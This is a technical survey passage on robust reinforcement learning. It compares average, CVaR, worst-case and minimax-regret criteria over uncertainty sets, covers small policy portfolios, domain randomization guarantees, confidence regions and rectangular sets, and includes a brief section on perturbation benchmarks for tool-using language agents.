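A company may know that its delivery robot will go to one of six buildings, but not which one. The buildings can have different floors (transition kernels), different payments for deliveries (rewards) and different loading docks (starting states). They only have to share their states and actions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies such lists of environments. A range for a physical parameter such as friction also defines a set of environments,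 but an infinite one. In both cases, the adversary chooses one whole environment, so it can't combine the slippery floor of one building with the low payments of another.

### Four criteria for the same list

Suppose there are two equally likely environments, one hard and one easy, and two candidate policies. The cautious policy has a return of 2 in the hard environment and 3 in the easy one. The bold policy has a return of 1 in the hard environment and 10 in the easy one. The best achievable return is therefore 2 in the hard environment and 10 in the easy one.

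| Criterion | What the designer optimises | Cautious | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | highest mean return | 2.5 | 5.5 | bold |
| CVaR, worst three quarters | highest mean over the worst 75% of cases | 2.33 | 4 | bold |
| CVaR, worst half | highest mean over the worst 50% of cases | 2 | 1 | cautious |
| Worst case | highest minimum return | 2 | 1 | cautious |
| Minimax regret | smallest maximum regret | 7 | 1 | bold |

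Domain randomization maximises a weighted average over the environments, so it needs a weight for each one. The choice of policy isn't very sensitive to the weights here, because the bold policy has the best average unless the hard environment's weight is above 7/8.

CVaR lies between the average and the worst case. In this example, the bold policy has a higher CVaR than the cautious one only when the fraction is above about 0.57. Rajeswaran and coauthors used CVaR in EPOpt (2016), an early method that trained a policy on an ensemble of simulated models. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) estimates CVaR by sampling environments from the set, sorting them by the policy's predicted return and averaging the lowest returns. With a fraction of 0.1 and only ten samples, this average depends on a single environment, so small fractions need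 many samples.

The worst-case criterion compares these two policies only in the hard environment, where both have their lowest return. Even if the bold policy earned 1,000 in the easy environment, the cautious policy would still be chosen. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) object in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this criterion can't distinguish a bad policy from an environment that is hard for every policy. Suppose every policy received an extra 5 in the hard environment. The cautious policy's lowest return would then be 3 and the bold policy's would be 6, so the bold policy would be chosen instead. The regrets would stay the same, because the best achievable return there would also rise by 5.

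A weakness of regret is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody uses. Suppose we add a specialist policy that earns 9 in the hard environment and 0 in the easy one. The best achievable return in the hard environment is now 9, so the maximum regret is 7 for the cautious policy, 8 for the bold one and 10 for the specialist. Minimising maximum regret now selects the cautious policy, although the returns of the cautious and bold policies haven't changed. Regret is therefore suitable only if what matters is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return. For a robot that must not damage itself, the return may matter more than the shortfall.

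### From uncertain rewards to small sets of policies

Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to MDPs with imprecise rewards around 2010. If the kernel is known and there are only a few possible reward functions, regret is hardly more difficult to optimise than the worst case. The designer solves an ordinary MDP for each reward function to find the best return, then subtracts it from the policy's return under that reward function. Maximising the smallest of these differences minimises the maximum regret, and the linear program for reward scenarios needs only one extra constant in each constraint to do this.

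A continuous set of rewards is harder. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the best achievable return is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. A fixed policy's regret is this maximum minus a linear function, so it is also convex and is largest at a corner of the reward polytope, which can have too many corners to list. For the worst-case return, duality avoids listing them, but it doesn't work for regret because the adversary maximises a convex function instead of minimising a linear one.

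Later work extended regret to uncertain transition kernels. Lutz and colleagues report that Ahmed and coauthors gave an exact integer program and faster approximations in 2013, and that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes developed a form of value iteration for regret in 2021. Each method produces a single policy.

Lutz and colleagues instead prepare a set of k policies and assume that someone identifies the environment shortly before the policy starts. Their example is a rescue team that plans for several possible layouts of a disaster area, then surveys the site and picks a plan. Preparing a plan for every layout may be impractical, because people have to approve and practise each one. The set's regret in an environment is the regret of its best policy there, and the designer minimises the largest of these values:

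$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_{i}\ \min_{j}\ \big(V_i^* - R_i(\pi_j)\big)$$

Here Vᵢ* is the best return achievable in environment i, and Rᵢ(π) is the return of policy π there. In the first example, before anyone found the specialist, the cautious and bold policies together have a regret of 0.

Their algorithm, KAPS, uses two nested searches. The outer search divides the environments into k groups, and the inner search looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret in each group. Adding an environment to a group can never lower the group's regret, so the algorithm can discard a partial grouping as soon as one group is certain to do worse than the best solution so far. On all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. Preparing a few policies may therefore be enough to get most of the benefit of adapting to the environment,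 provided that the survey identifies the environment correctly.

### What regret costs to compute

Minimising regret over a list of environments is NP-hard even for a single policy. Lutz and colleagues prove this for deterministic policies without memory. They turn a logic formula into a list of environments for which a zero-regret policy exists only if some assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies the formula.

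Even for an sa-rectangular set, where the worst-case return of a given policy is easy to compute, Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether the policy's regret stays below a threshold is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers are quick to check. Regret compares the policy with the best one for the same environment, and a kernel that is bad for the given policy may be just as bad for the best one. The adversary therefore can't simply choose the worst transition at each state.

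An example from Engelen and colleagues shows the effect. Suppose a robot tries a gate, which is closed with probability x on each attempt. If the gate is open, the robot reaches a state worth 2. If it is closed, the robot can either give up and earn nothing or go back and try again. With γ = 1/2, the returns are

$$R(\text{give up}) = 1 - x, \qquad R(\text{try again}) = \frac{1-x}{1-x/4}$$

Both returns are lowest at x = 1, so the worst case is easy to find. The regret of giving up is the difference between them, x(1 − x)/(4 − x). It is 0 if the gate is always open or always closed, and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. Checking only the two extremes would therefore suggest that giving up has no regret. The square root causes the same kind of difficulty with exact computation as L2 kernel sets do.

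These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't rule out good approximations. But a designer who wants a certified regret may have to keep the problem small or accept a bound on the regret.

### Why memory can help

If the environments differ only in their rewards and the policy can't observe those rewards, memory doesn't help under any of the four criteria. Each criterion depends only on a policy's returns in the listed environments, and a stationary policy can match all of these returns by the earlier argument about occupancy measures.

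When the kernels differ, past transitions give information about which environment the policy is in. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent at a start state has two actions, and γ = 1/2. In model 1, the first action ends the task with a return of 1, and the second does nothing. In model 2, the second action ends the task with a return of 4, and the first does nothing. If the agent tries one action and is still at the start, it must be in the model where the other action ends the task.

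A policy without memory can't use this information. If it takes the first action with probability x on every attempt, its returns are 2x/(1 + x) in model 1 and 8(1 − x)/(2 − x) in model 2. The results below show the best value of each criterion, calculated from these formulas and from the returns possible with memory.

| Criterion | Best without memory | Best with memory | What the policy with memory does |
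|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 0.93 | 1 | tries the first action, then the second |
| Average return, equal weights | 2 | 2.25 | tries the second action, then the first |
| Maximum regret | 0.59 | 0.40 | starts with the second action 80% of the time, then switches |

Memory helps under every criterion, but the best action to try first depends on the criterion. Starting with the first action earns 1 in model 1 and 2 in model 2, while starting with the second earns 0.5 and 4. Starting with the first therefore has the better worst case, but starting with the second is better on average and on regret, because it gains 2 in model 2 and loses only 0.5 in model 1.

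If the policy can use memory, the best worst-case return also equals the best average return under the least favourable weights. But finding these weights in domain randomization does not guarantee a robust policy, just as solving the MDP for the least favourable reward did not earlier. In this example, the least favourable weighting puts everything on model 1. A policy that always takes the first action is optimal for that weighting, but it earns nothing in model 2.

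Memory also makes the problem hard to solve exactly. Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard with as few as two kernels, for both the average and the worst case. Domain randomization is easier to implement than a max-min method, but its objective is still hard to optimise exactly.

This is also why Lutz and colleagues exclude memory from their sets of policies. A single policy with memory could identify which environment it is in and follow a different plan in each, so k would no longer limit how many plans people have to approve.

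### Identifying the environment while acting

A policy may identify some properties of the environment quickly and others only when it is too late. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a robot must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, while the farther one accepts all sizes. After a few movements, the robot can work out how strongly its arm responds to commands, but it can't learn the peg's size until it tries to insert it. It should therefore adapt to the arm's strength and stay cautious about the peg's size.

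Their method, SIRSA, trains one policy that receives a description of the uncertainty set as an input, so the set can change during use without new training. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a centre and width for each unknown parameter.
2. Several neural networks use the agent's recent history to predict the parameters.
3. The mean of their predictions becomes the new centre, and their standard deviation becomes the new width.
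4. The policy chooses an action suited to a low CVaR fraction of the new set, and the process repeats.

In control tasks that included peg insertion, SIRSA had better worst-case performance in new environments than earlier methods that used only identification or only robust training.

The rule for updating the width has a flaw, however. The networks are trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the plausible values. If a peg is equally likely to be 1 or 3 centimetres wide and the history contains no information about its size, well-trained networks will all predict 2. Their standard deviation is then close to 0, so the agent treats 2 centimetres as certain, even though no peg is that size. Disagreement between networks measures how much they still have to learn from the training data, not how much the history leaves unknown.

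Engelen and colleagues prepare a portfolio of memoryless policies before deployment, and a simple algorithm chooses among them afterwards. In their introductory example, an actuator has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1. The designer can choose a calibration c from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, and the probability of success is 1 − (p − c)². The best single calibration is 1/2, which has a maximum regret of 1/4. The portfolio 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and adding 1/4 and 3/4 reduces it to 1/64.

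For larger problems, they divide the range of each of two parameters into ten parts, giving 100 cells. They compute the best policy for the midpoint of each cell and estimate that policy's regret in every other cell. They then group policies with similar regrets and keep one from each group. The table gives the maximum regret over 1,000 sampled environments, averaged over three repetitions, for controlling the climate of a data centre and for flying a drone through wind.

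| Policies in the portfolio | Data centre | Drone, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.28 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 2.79 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The second policy helps most, as in the work of Lutz and colleagues. But even the single policy loses less than 1 per cent of the highest possible return in the data centre, which is 2,080. These benchmarks show that a small portfolio can cover the set, but they do not show that adapting helps much there.

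Engelen and colleagues also report that their portfolios of every size beat the best single policy on the three largest benchmarks. The comparison can't be fair, because a portfolio of one policy can't beat the best single policy. They calculated the best single policy's regret from pessimistic estimates for whole cells, but the portfolios' regret from individual samples, which can miss the worst environment.

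The portfolio's regret is also calculated as if the agent already knew which policy is best. To find out, the agent runs the policies for 100 steps at a time and uses UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options with a high plausible return. With ten policies in the data centre, UCB had identified the best one in only about half of the tests after 10,000 runs, or a million steps, although the policy it recommended by then was almost as good. But a rescue robot has no time for 10,000 runs, and some of them would use policies that are bad for its environment. SIRSA can adapt within one run because it learns from individual transitions, whereas UCB learns only from the returns.

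### Guarantees for domain randomization

Domain randomization is the easiest of the four criteria to use with existing training software because it needs neither an adversary nor a list of optimal returns. In the MuJoCo tests described earlier, its worst-case performance was sometimes better than that of methods designed for the worst case. Theoretical results give it some support, but mostly for policies with memory.

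Chen and coauthors (2022) analysed training on M equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real environment. As summarised and tightened by Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, their bounds on the regret in the real environment over an episode of H steps grow in proportion to

$$M^3 \log(MH) \quad \text{or} \quad \sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

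The first bound applies if the simulators differ from each other by a clear margin. It hardly grows with H, because a policy with memory can identify the environment early and then act almost optimally. The second bound doesn't require this margin. With M = 10 and H = 1,000, it is about 3,000 before any constant factor, which is more than the return can be if each reward is at most 1, since that return can't exceed 1,000. The bounds therefore explain why randomization can work over long episodes, but they rarely guarantee a useful return.

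Uniform randomization also ignores any data from the real environment. Offline domain randomization uses a fixed dataset of real transitions to choose the distribution of simulator parameters before training. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version that fits a normal distribution by maximising

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[P_\xi(s,a,s')\big]$$

where ξ is the vector of parameters and the sum is over the transitions in the dataset. They prove that, as the dataset grows, the distribution converges to the true parameters, with a spread of zero. The proof assumes that one of the simulators matches the real environment, that every observed transition has a probability above some minimum, and that the data can distinguish the true parameters from every other distribution.

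This supports using the method to estimate a simulator, but not to decide how much uncertainty to train for. With unlimited data, the randomization disappears. With limited data, the fitted spread need not reflect the designer's remaining uncertainty, because the formula averages over ξ separately for each transition, as if the parameters changed at every step. For the ramp with a success probability of 0.9, a distribution that gives equal weight to 0.8 and 1 makes the same prediction as one that gives all its weight to 0.9. No number of trials can distinguish between them under this formula, so the last assumption fails. In such cases, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the estimate approaches the set of distributions that fit the data equally well.

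### When averages hide dangerous environments

Averaging is riskier when the policy must respect a safety limit. Suppose a robot is allowed to fall at most once an hour, and it falls 0.2 times an hour on one floor and 1.6 times on another. Its average of 0.9 meets the limit in training, but it breaks the limit on the second floor.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, show how far an average can understate the real cost, where "cost" means an amount of unsafe behaviour that must stay within a budget. They prove that

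$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \text{average } C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average } D$$

Here D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in simulation. L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change from one state to another. The second term is small for a policy that mostly visits states where the simulators are accurate.

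A designer can't calculate D without data from the real environment, so SPiDR uses how much simulators' predictions differ. At each training step, it simulates the next state under several sets of parameters and adds up the variances of the predictions. It then adds a multiple of this sum to the cost and leaves the rest of training unchanged. The policy learns to avoid situations where the result depends heavily on unknown parameters, such as moments when a walking robot could stumble.

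As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, without training on the real machines. They trained policies with five random seeds and ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR stayed within the safety budget on both. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines. SPiDR's extra caution did not noticeably reduce performance on the Go1, and it improved performance on the car because the policies trained with domain randomization often drove past the target.

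These are some of the best tests of a robust method on real hardware, but they involve only two machines. The safety proof also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the real mismatch. If all the simulators have the same wrong motor delay, their predictions match and the penalty is zero. An ensemble of reward models likewise can't detect an error that all its members share. As and colleagues acknowledge that the correct penalty depends on quantities that a designer can estimate only with data from the real environment.

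### Randomizing the environment of a language agent

Domain randomization also applies to language models that use software tools. Their environment includes the user's request, the list of available tools and the replies from those tools, and any of these can differ from the clean examples used in training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 22 kinds of change from reported failures and documented effects, applied them to 199 tasks and tested 21 models, most of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

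| Part of the environment | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | typing errors in the request | less than 5% |
| Action | two tools with the same name | not in the headline results |
| "Reward" | misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed | about 40% |
| Transition | the first tool call fails or times out | about 30% |

The "reward" changes affect only the text describing the tools. The correct answer and its score stay the same, so these changes test how the agent interprets information, not whether it can handle an uncertain reward function.

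Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a random mixture of all the observation, action and reward changes. Compared with the same model trained on clean examples, it recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy lost to reward changes and about 27 per cent of that lost to transition changes, which were not included in its training. Training on the mixture did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean tasks, which was 64.3 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the model trained on clean examples.

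Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model learned to be more persistent after a failure. It recovered an equal share of the loss on the reward changes it had practised and on unfamiliar changes, which suggests that it learned something general but also means that direct practice gave no added benefit. Most of the loss remained in both categories, and a result from one small model may not apply to much stronger ones.

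### Targets outside the set

None of these methods gives a useful guarantee for an arbitrary environment outside the set. The average, CVaR, worst case and regret all depend on returns in the listed environments, so a policy can have the best possible score in those environments and still fail in one that the designer left out.

A guarantee is possible only if the designer also limits how far the real environment can be from the set. Fickinger and colleagues give such a bound for a fitted simulator. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and fitted next-state distributions, over all state-action pairs. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an episode of H steps, their proof shows that the policy's regret in the real environment is at most its regret in the fitted one plus 2H²Δ. (The theorem states a looser bound, with 4H²Δ.) With H = 100 and Δ = 0.001, the extra regret can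 be up to 20 out of a possible return of 100. At Δ = 0.005, the added term reaches 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is for a fitted environment that draws new parameters at every step, whereas domain randomization usually keeps them fixed for a whole episode.

Policies that identify their environment face an additional risk, because they may rule out every listed environment but one and then act as if that one were real, even when the real environment is not on the list. In the example with two actions, the policy with the best worst case tries the first action and, if it is still at the start, acts as if it were in model 2. Suppose that in the real environment the first action works half the time and the second never works. After one failure, the policy switches permanently to the second action, so its expected return is 0.5. The best policy without memory has a lower worst-case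 return over the listed environments, but its expected return here is about 0.61 because it keeps trying both actions.

An agent can sometimes detect that its environment isn't on the list, because its observations are very unlikely in every listed environment. Schnitzer and colleagues similarly learned that their formulas were wrong when they got an empty set of parameters. The agent can then switch to a cautious fallback policy, but this works only if it detects the difference before the difference does any harm.

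Experiments show that robust training can still help outside the set. The language agent recovered some accuracy on failures that were not in its training. In one of SPiDR's simulated tests, the training simulator left out some of the physics of a race car, and SPiDR was the only one of the four methods compared that stayed within the safety budget. A designer can also add more environments to the list, which makes it more likely to include the real one, but each addition can lower the return that the best policy can guarantee.

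## How do the size and shape of the set decide how cautious the policy is?

Adding members to an uncertainty set can lower a policy's worst-case return but cannot raise it, because the adversary keeps its old options and gains new ones. The chosen policy may stay the same over a wide range of radii and then change abruptly, as when the robot switched from the ramp to the corridor at ρ = 0.2. Which policy results depends on both the amount of data and how the designer turns the data into a set.

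### How many trials the ramp needs

Suppose the robot has crossed the ramp successfully in 90 per cent of n trials. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to lie from the true mean. At 95 per cent confidence, it gives the radius

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

| Trials | Radius | Ramp, worst case | Corridor | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
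| 20 | 0.30 | 5.96 | 7 | corridor |
| 40 | 0.21 | 6.85 | 7 | corridor |
| 50 | 0.19 | 7.08 | 7 | ramp |
| 100 | 0.14 | 7.64 | 7 | ramp |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 8.57 | 7 | ramp |

Halving the radius takes four times as many trials. If the true success rate is 0.9, a robot that has run only 20 trials gives up an expected reward of 2 on every trip, and 30 more trials would end that loss.

The choice of method can matter as much as the extra trials. Every row below uses 18 successes in 20 trials and 95 per cent confidence.

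| Method | Lowest success rate | Ramp, worst case | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, both sides | 0.60 | 5.96 | corridor |
| Hoeffding, lower side only | 0.63 | 6.26 | corridor |
| Exact binomial, both sides | 0.68 | 6.83 | corridor |
| Exact binomial, lower side only | 0.72 | 7.17 | ramp |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, lower side only | 0.73 | 7.29 | ramp |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded outcome, so it is loose for simple successes and failures. In a two-sided interval, half the permitted error also covers the possibility that the ramp is better than it looks, which can't hurt the robot.

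### Plotting nominal against worst-case return

Xu and Mannor propose treating nominal and worst-case performance as separate goals. For a fixed uncertainty set, each policy can then be plotted as a point with its nominal return on one axis and its worst-case return on the other. The useful policies lie on the outer edge, where raising one return means lowering the other.

With ρ = 0.3, the ramp is at (9, 6) and the corridor at (7, 7). Random choices between them fall on the straight line that joins the two points, so each unit of worst-case return gained lowers nominal return by 2 units. In Xu and Mannor's machine-replacement example, each unit cut from the worst-case cost raised the nominal cost by only about 0.55 units. If the designer can pick between policies at random, the edge never bends inwards, because a mixture guarantees at least the average of its members' worst cases. The first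 steps away from the nominal policy therefore gain the most worst-case return for each unit of nominal return lost.

To find points on the edge, a designer can maximise λ times the nominal return plus 1 − λ times the worst-case return, for different weights λ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.3, this score for the ramp is

$$9\lambda + 6(1-\lambda) = 10\,\big(0.9 - 0.3(1-\lambda)\big)$$

which is also its worst-case return for a radius of 0.3(1 − λ). Weighting the nominal model more heavily has the same effect here as shrinking the set. The two are equivalent whenever the return is linear in the uncertain quantity and the set shrinks evenly towards the nominal model. That covers uncertain rewards with known dynamics, but not kernels over many steps in general.

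The radius of an uncertainty set can reflect how cautious the designer wants to be as well as what they believe about the environment. A designer who starts with a 95 per cent interval and shrinks it until nominal performance looks acceptable has chosen a trade-off between nominal performance and robustness, and can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

### Confidence regions for a whole MDP

An MDP has many unknown distributions, and a confidence region has to cover all of them at once. Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), give the standard radius for an L1 set around each estimated distribution:

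$$\psi(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{S A\, 2^S}{\delta}}$$

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n(s, a) is the number of transitions observed from the state-action pair (s, a), and δ is the permitted probability of error. The factor SA allows for an error at any state-action pair, and the factor 2^S allows for an error in the total probability of any group of next states.

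With 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 20 observations of each pair, the radius is 2.8. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in this distance, so the set contains every possible kernel and the data have no effect. Reducing the radius to 0.4, which lets the adversary move 0.2 of the probability, requires about 980 observations of each pair, or about 390,000 in all. Under restrictive assumptions, Russel and Petrik replace 2^S with S, which reduces the 980 to about 170.

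In their experiments, they also made the standard sets less cautious by excluding every transition absent from the data. As with a KL set, the weakness is that the worst case can't include a fall down a stairwell if the data contain no such fall.

### Percentile optimisation

A confidence region is often more than a designer needs. The designer may only want a return that the chosen policy will reach with 95 per cent probability, given what is still unknown about the model. In 2010 Delage and Mannor studied this goal as percentile optimisation:

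$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(R(\pi, M) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over models M, so the designer needs a distribution over them. Unlike CVaR, the percentile does not measure how bad the returns below y are.

The problem is fairly easy if the kernel is known and the rewards have a Gaussian distribution with mean r̂ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy's return is the inner product ⟨μ, r⟩, so it is also Gaussian, and for δ = 0.05 its percentile is

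$$y = \langle \mu, \hat r\rangle - 1.645\,\sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma\, \mu}$$

This objective is concave in the occupancy measure μ, so standard convex solvers can maximise it over the fixed polytope of possible measures. An error in the transition kernel enters the return through a matrix inverse, so the return is not Gaussian even if the errors are, and its percentile has no comparable formula. Russel and Petrik, citing Delage and Mannor, describe the general problem as NP-hard.

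The Gaussian case also shows how much caution a confidence region can add. Suppose a robot crosses ten cells once each for a nominal return of 10, and each cell's reward has an independent error with standard deviation 0.5. The return has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding 7.40, but the worst return within a ball that contains all ten true rewards with 95 per cent probability is only 3.23. If the robot can earn a guaranteed 7 elsewhere, it takes the route under the percentile objective but rejects it under the confidence ball.

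A smaller ball, with a radius of 1.645 standard deviations, gives exactly the right bound of 7.40, though it has about a 1 per cent chance of containing the true rewards.

### A valid set need not contain the true model

Russel and Petrik make the same point for transition kernels. In their example, ten observed transitions from one state led to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times, and the prior treats all distributions as equally likely. If the first two next states are worth 0 and the third is worth 1, the value of the move is the probability of reaching the third state, which has a 90 per cent chance of being above 0.29. A set containing a single distribution, with 0.29 on the third state, therefore gives a valid lower bound at the 90 per cent level, even though the probability that this distribution is exactly right is zero.

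For a known value function v, the set only has to contain one distribution whose average value is at or below the required percentile. The difficulty is that v depends on the policy, which depends on the set. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF, deals with this by repetition:

1. Start with a guess for v.
2. For each state-action pair, find the smallest L1 ball that contains a sufficiently pessimistic distribution for every v on the list so far. The centre of the ball can move.
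3. Solve the robust MDP for these balls to get a new v.
4. Stop if the balls are also pessimistic enough for the new v. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The loop may never stop, so after 100 rounds the program switches to an ordinary Bayesian credible region, a ball around the average model that contains most of the posterior probability.

The argument works only in a Bayesian setting, where the data are fixed, so the policy and its value function are fixed too and only the true model is uncertain. A frequentist guarantee has to hold over repeated datasets, each of which may lead to a different policy. An optimiser tends to choose policies whose estimated returns are too high by chance, and a bound that is valid for one policy chosen in advance doesn't account for this.

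Russel and Petrik measured the gap between each method's guaranteed return and the best possible return in the true model. On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, Bayesian credible regions reduced this gap only slightly compared with Hoeffding sets, because the prior carried little information. RSVF reduced it considerably. On a population growth model with an informative prior, credible regions did better, and RSVF again improved on them.

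None of the robust methods' guarantees failed in any test. If a method's guarantees had failed 5 per cent of the time, as permitted, the chance of seeing no failures over the 100 RiverSwim datasets would have been less than 1 per cent, so even RSVF was too cautious. This is probably partly because RSVF divides the permitted error among all state-action pairs and still uses a rectangular set. The gap depends on both the quality of the policy and the tightness of its guarantee, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the robot would collect more reward.

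### Updating the set during use

RSVF works on a fixed batch of data, whereas Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, update the posterior after every episode and re-centre the uncertainty set to match. Their agent chooses actions by adding a random bonus to each action's robust value, and the bonus is larger for actions it has seldom tried. This offsets a problem with worst-case learning, in which an agent avoids actions it knows little about and so never learns more about them.

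In one of their tests, the uncertainty set was so wide that the robust agent learned not to move towards its goal, and it never reached the goal even under the nominal model. A rover had to cross a 10 × 10 grid, and each move towards the goal ended the run in failure with probability p. With the nominal p = 0.005, a trip of 15 moves succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. The uncertainty set, however, contained 15 values of p drawn from between 0 and 1. If the draws were uniform, the largest would be about 0.94 on average, and the trip would almost certainly fail.

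The Bayesian agent did reach the goal and was less sensitive to larger p than agents without robust training. But it used the neural-network version of the method, which keeps the set fixed and adds only the bonus, so its better performance is evidence that exploration helps, not that a better-calibrated set does.

### Removing implausible members

A designer can also keep the radius and remove members that could never occur. The contamination set lets the adversary send the agent to any state with probability R. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not across the map. They allow the adversary only the neighbours of the current state, meaning the states that some action can reach from there under the nominal model:

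$$\text{backup} = r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,v(s') + \gamma R \min_{s' \in N(s)} v(s')$$

In the original set, the minimum is over all states, so the last term is the same in every state. In a task that never ends, the best policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a discount factor of γ(1 − R). With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, this is 0.891, so the robust agent looks about 9 steps ahead instead of 100 and takes no special care near danger. If the minimum is only over neighbouring states, the last term is lower beside a cliff than far from it.

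Hwang and Hong tested this in a grid world where the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning took that path, while those trained with the neighbour set kept away from the edge. Training with the original contamination set failed to produce a robust policy. When nothing was perturbed, standard methods sometimes earned more reward than the robust ones.

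For larger problems, Hwang and Hong train a second agent to find the worst neighbour, which increased training time by about 60 to 150 per cent on three simulated robots. Picking neighbours at random instead gave similar performance, although the algorithm then averages over plausible disturbances and no longer seeks the worst one. On these tasks, which neighbours the set contained therefore seems to have mattered more than finding the worst of them.

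### Limiting how many things go wrong

With a rectangular set, the worst case can make every state bad at once, even if each state's deviation is plausible on its own. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu limit the number of deviations from the nominal model to D. Suppose a robot has to complete ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 nominally and 0.7 after a deviation.

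| Deviations allowed | Worst-case success over ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.16 |
| 10 (rectangular) | 0.03 |

If states deviate independently, with probabilities that add up to m, Mannor and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is at most

$$m + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right)$$

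If 100 states each have a 2 per cent chance of deviating and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 6.6, so D = 6 is enough. With 1,000 such states, D = 31 is enough, which is a smaller share of the total. The formula does not hold if the errors have a common cause, such as a worn wheel, which could make all 100 states deviate together.

The difficulty of the computation depends on when the adversary chooses. If it fixes the bad states in advance, the problem is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is just a line between two points. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if only rewards deviate. If the adversary decides during the run and the agent sees each deviation afterwards, backward induction works. Let d be the number of deviations left:

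$$v_t(s,d) = \max_a \min\Big\{\hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d),\ \min_{(r,P)\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_s}\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

The adversary either leaves the model alone and keeps its budget or uses one deviation now. When d = 0, it can only leave the model alone. The table of values is D + 1 times as large as usual. To defend the assumption that the agent sees deviations, Mannor and colleagues give examples that nobody would miss, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash.

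A k-rectangular set generalises this idea. The adversary's earlier choices can leave at most k different sets of options at later states, and the agent tracks which one applies. With a deviation budget, the number of deviations left determines the options. If a robot is either light or heavy, there are three possible sets, which contain both weights, only the light one or only the heavy one. A continuous range of weights generally gives infinitely many sets, so the method no longer applies directly. Grand-Clément points out that the agent in this model also observes the adversary's past choices of transition probabilities, which is much more information than the states it has visited.

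### Shared factors

When errors do have a common cause, a designer can describe many transition distributions as mixtures of a few unknown ones. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write

$$P(s,a,s') = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i(s')$$

The factors w¹, …, wʳ are unknown distributions over next states, and the weights u are known. For example, a machine's condition next month may depend on one factor for light use and another for heavy use, and each production plan is a known mixture of the two. The set is r-rectangular if the adversary chooses each factor independently. Without that restriction, factor sets can represent any uncertainty set, so the robust problem is intractable in general.

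An r-rectangular set ties many states together, yet in the standard case this does not make the policy any less cautious. If rewards don't depend on the next state, Grand-Clément proves that every stationary policy has the same worst case under the r-rectangular set as under the larger sa-rectangular set that drops the ties. For any values v, the adversary's best choice of each factor is the one with the lowest average value:

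$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s') = \sum_{i} u_{sa}(i)\ \min_{w^i}\ \sum_{s'} w^i(s')\,v(s')$$

That choice is the same at every state, so having to use it everywhere does not weaken the adversary. Ties between states make the policy less cautious only when different states have different worst cases, as with the robot for which being light was worse at one point and being heavy was worse at another.

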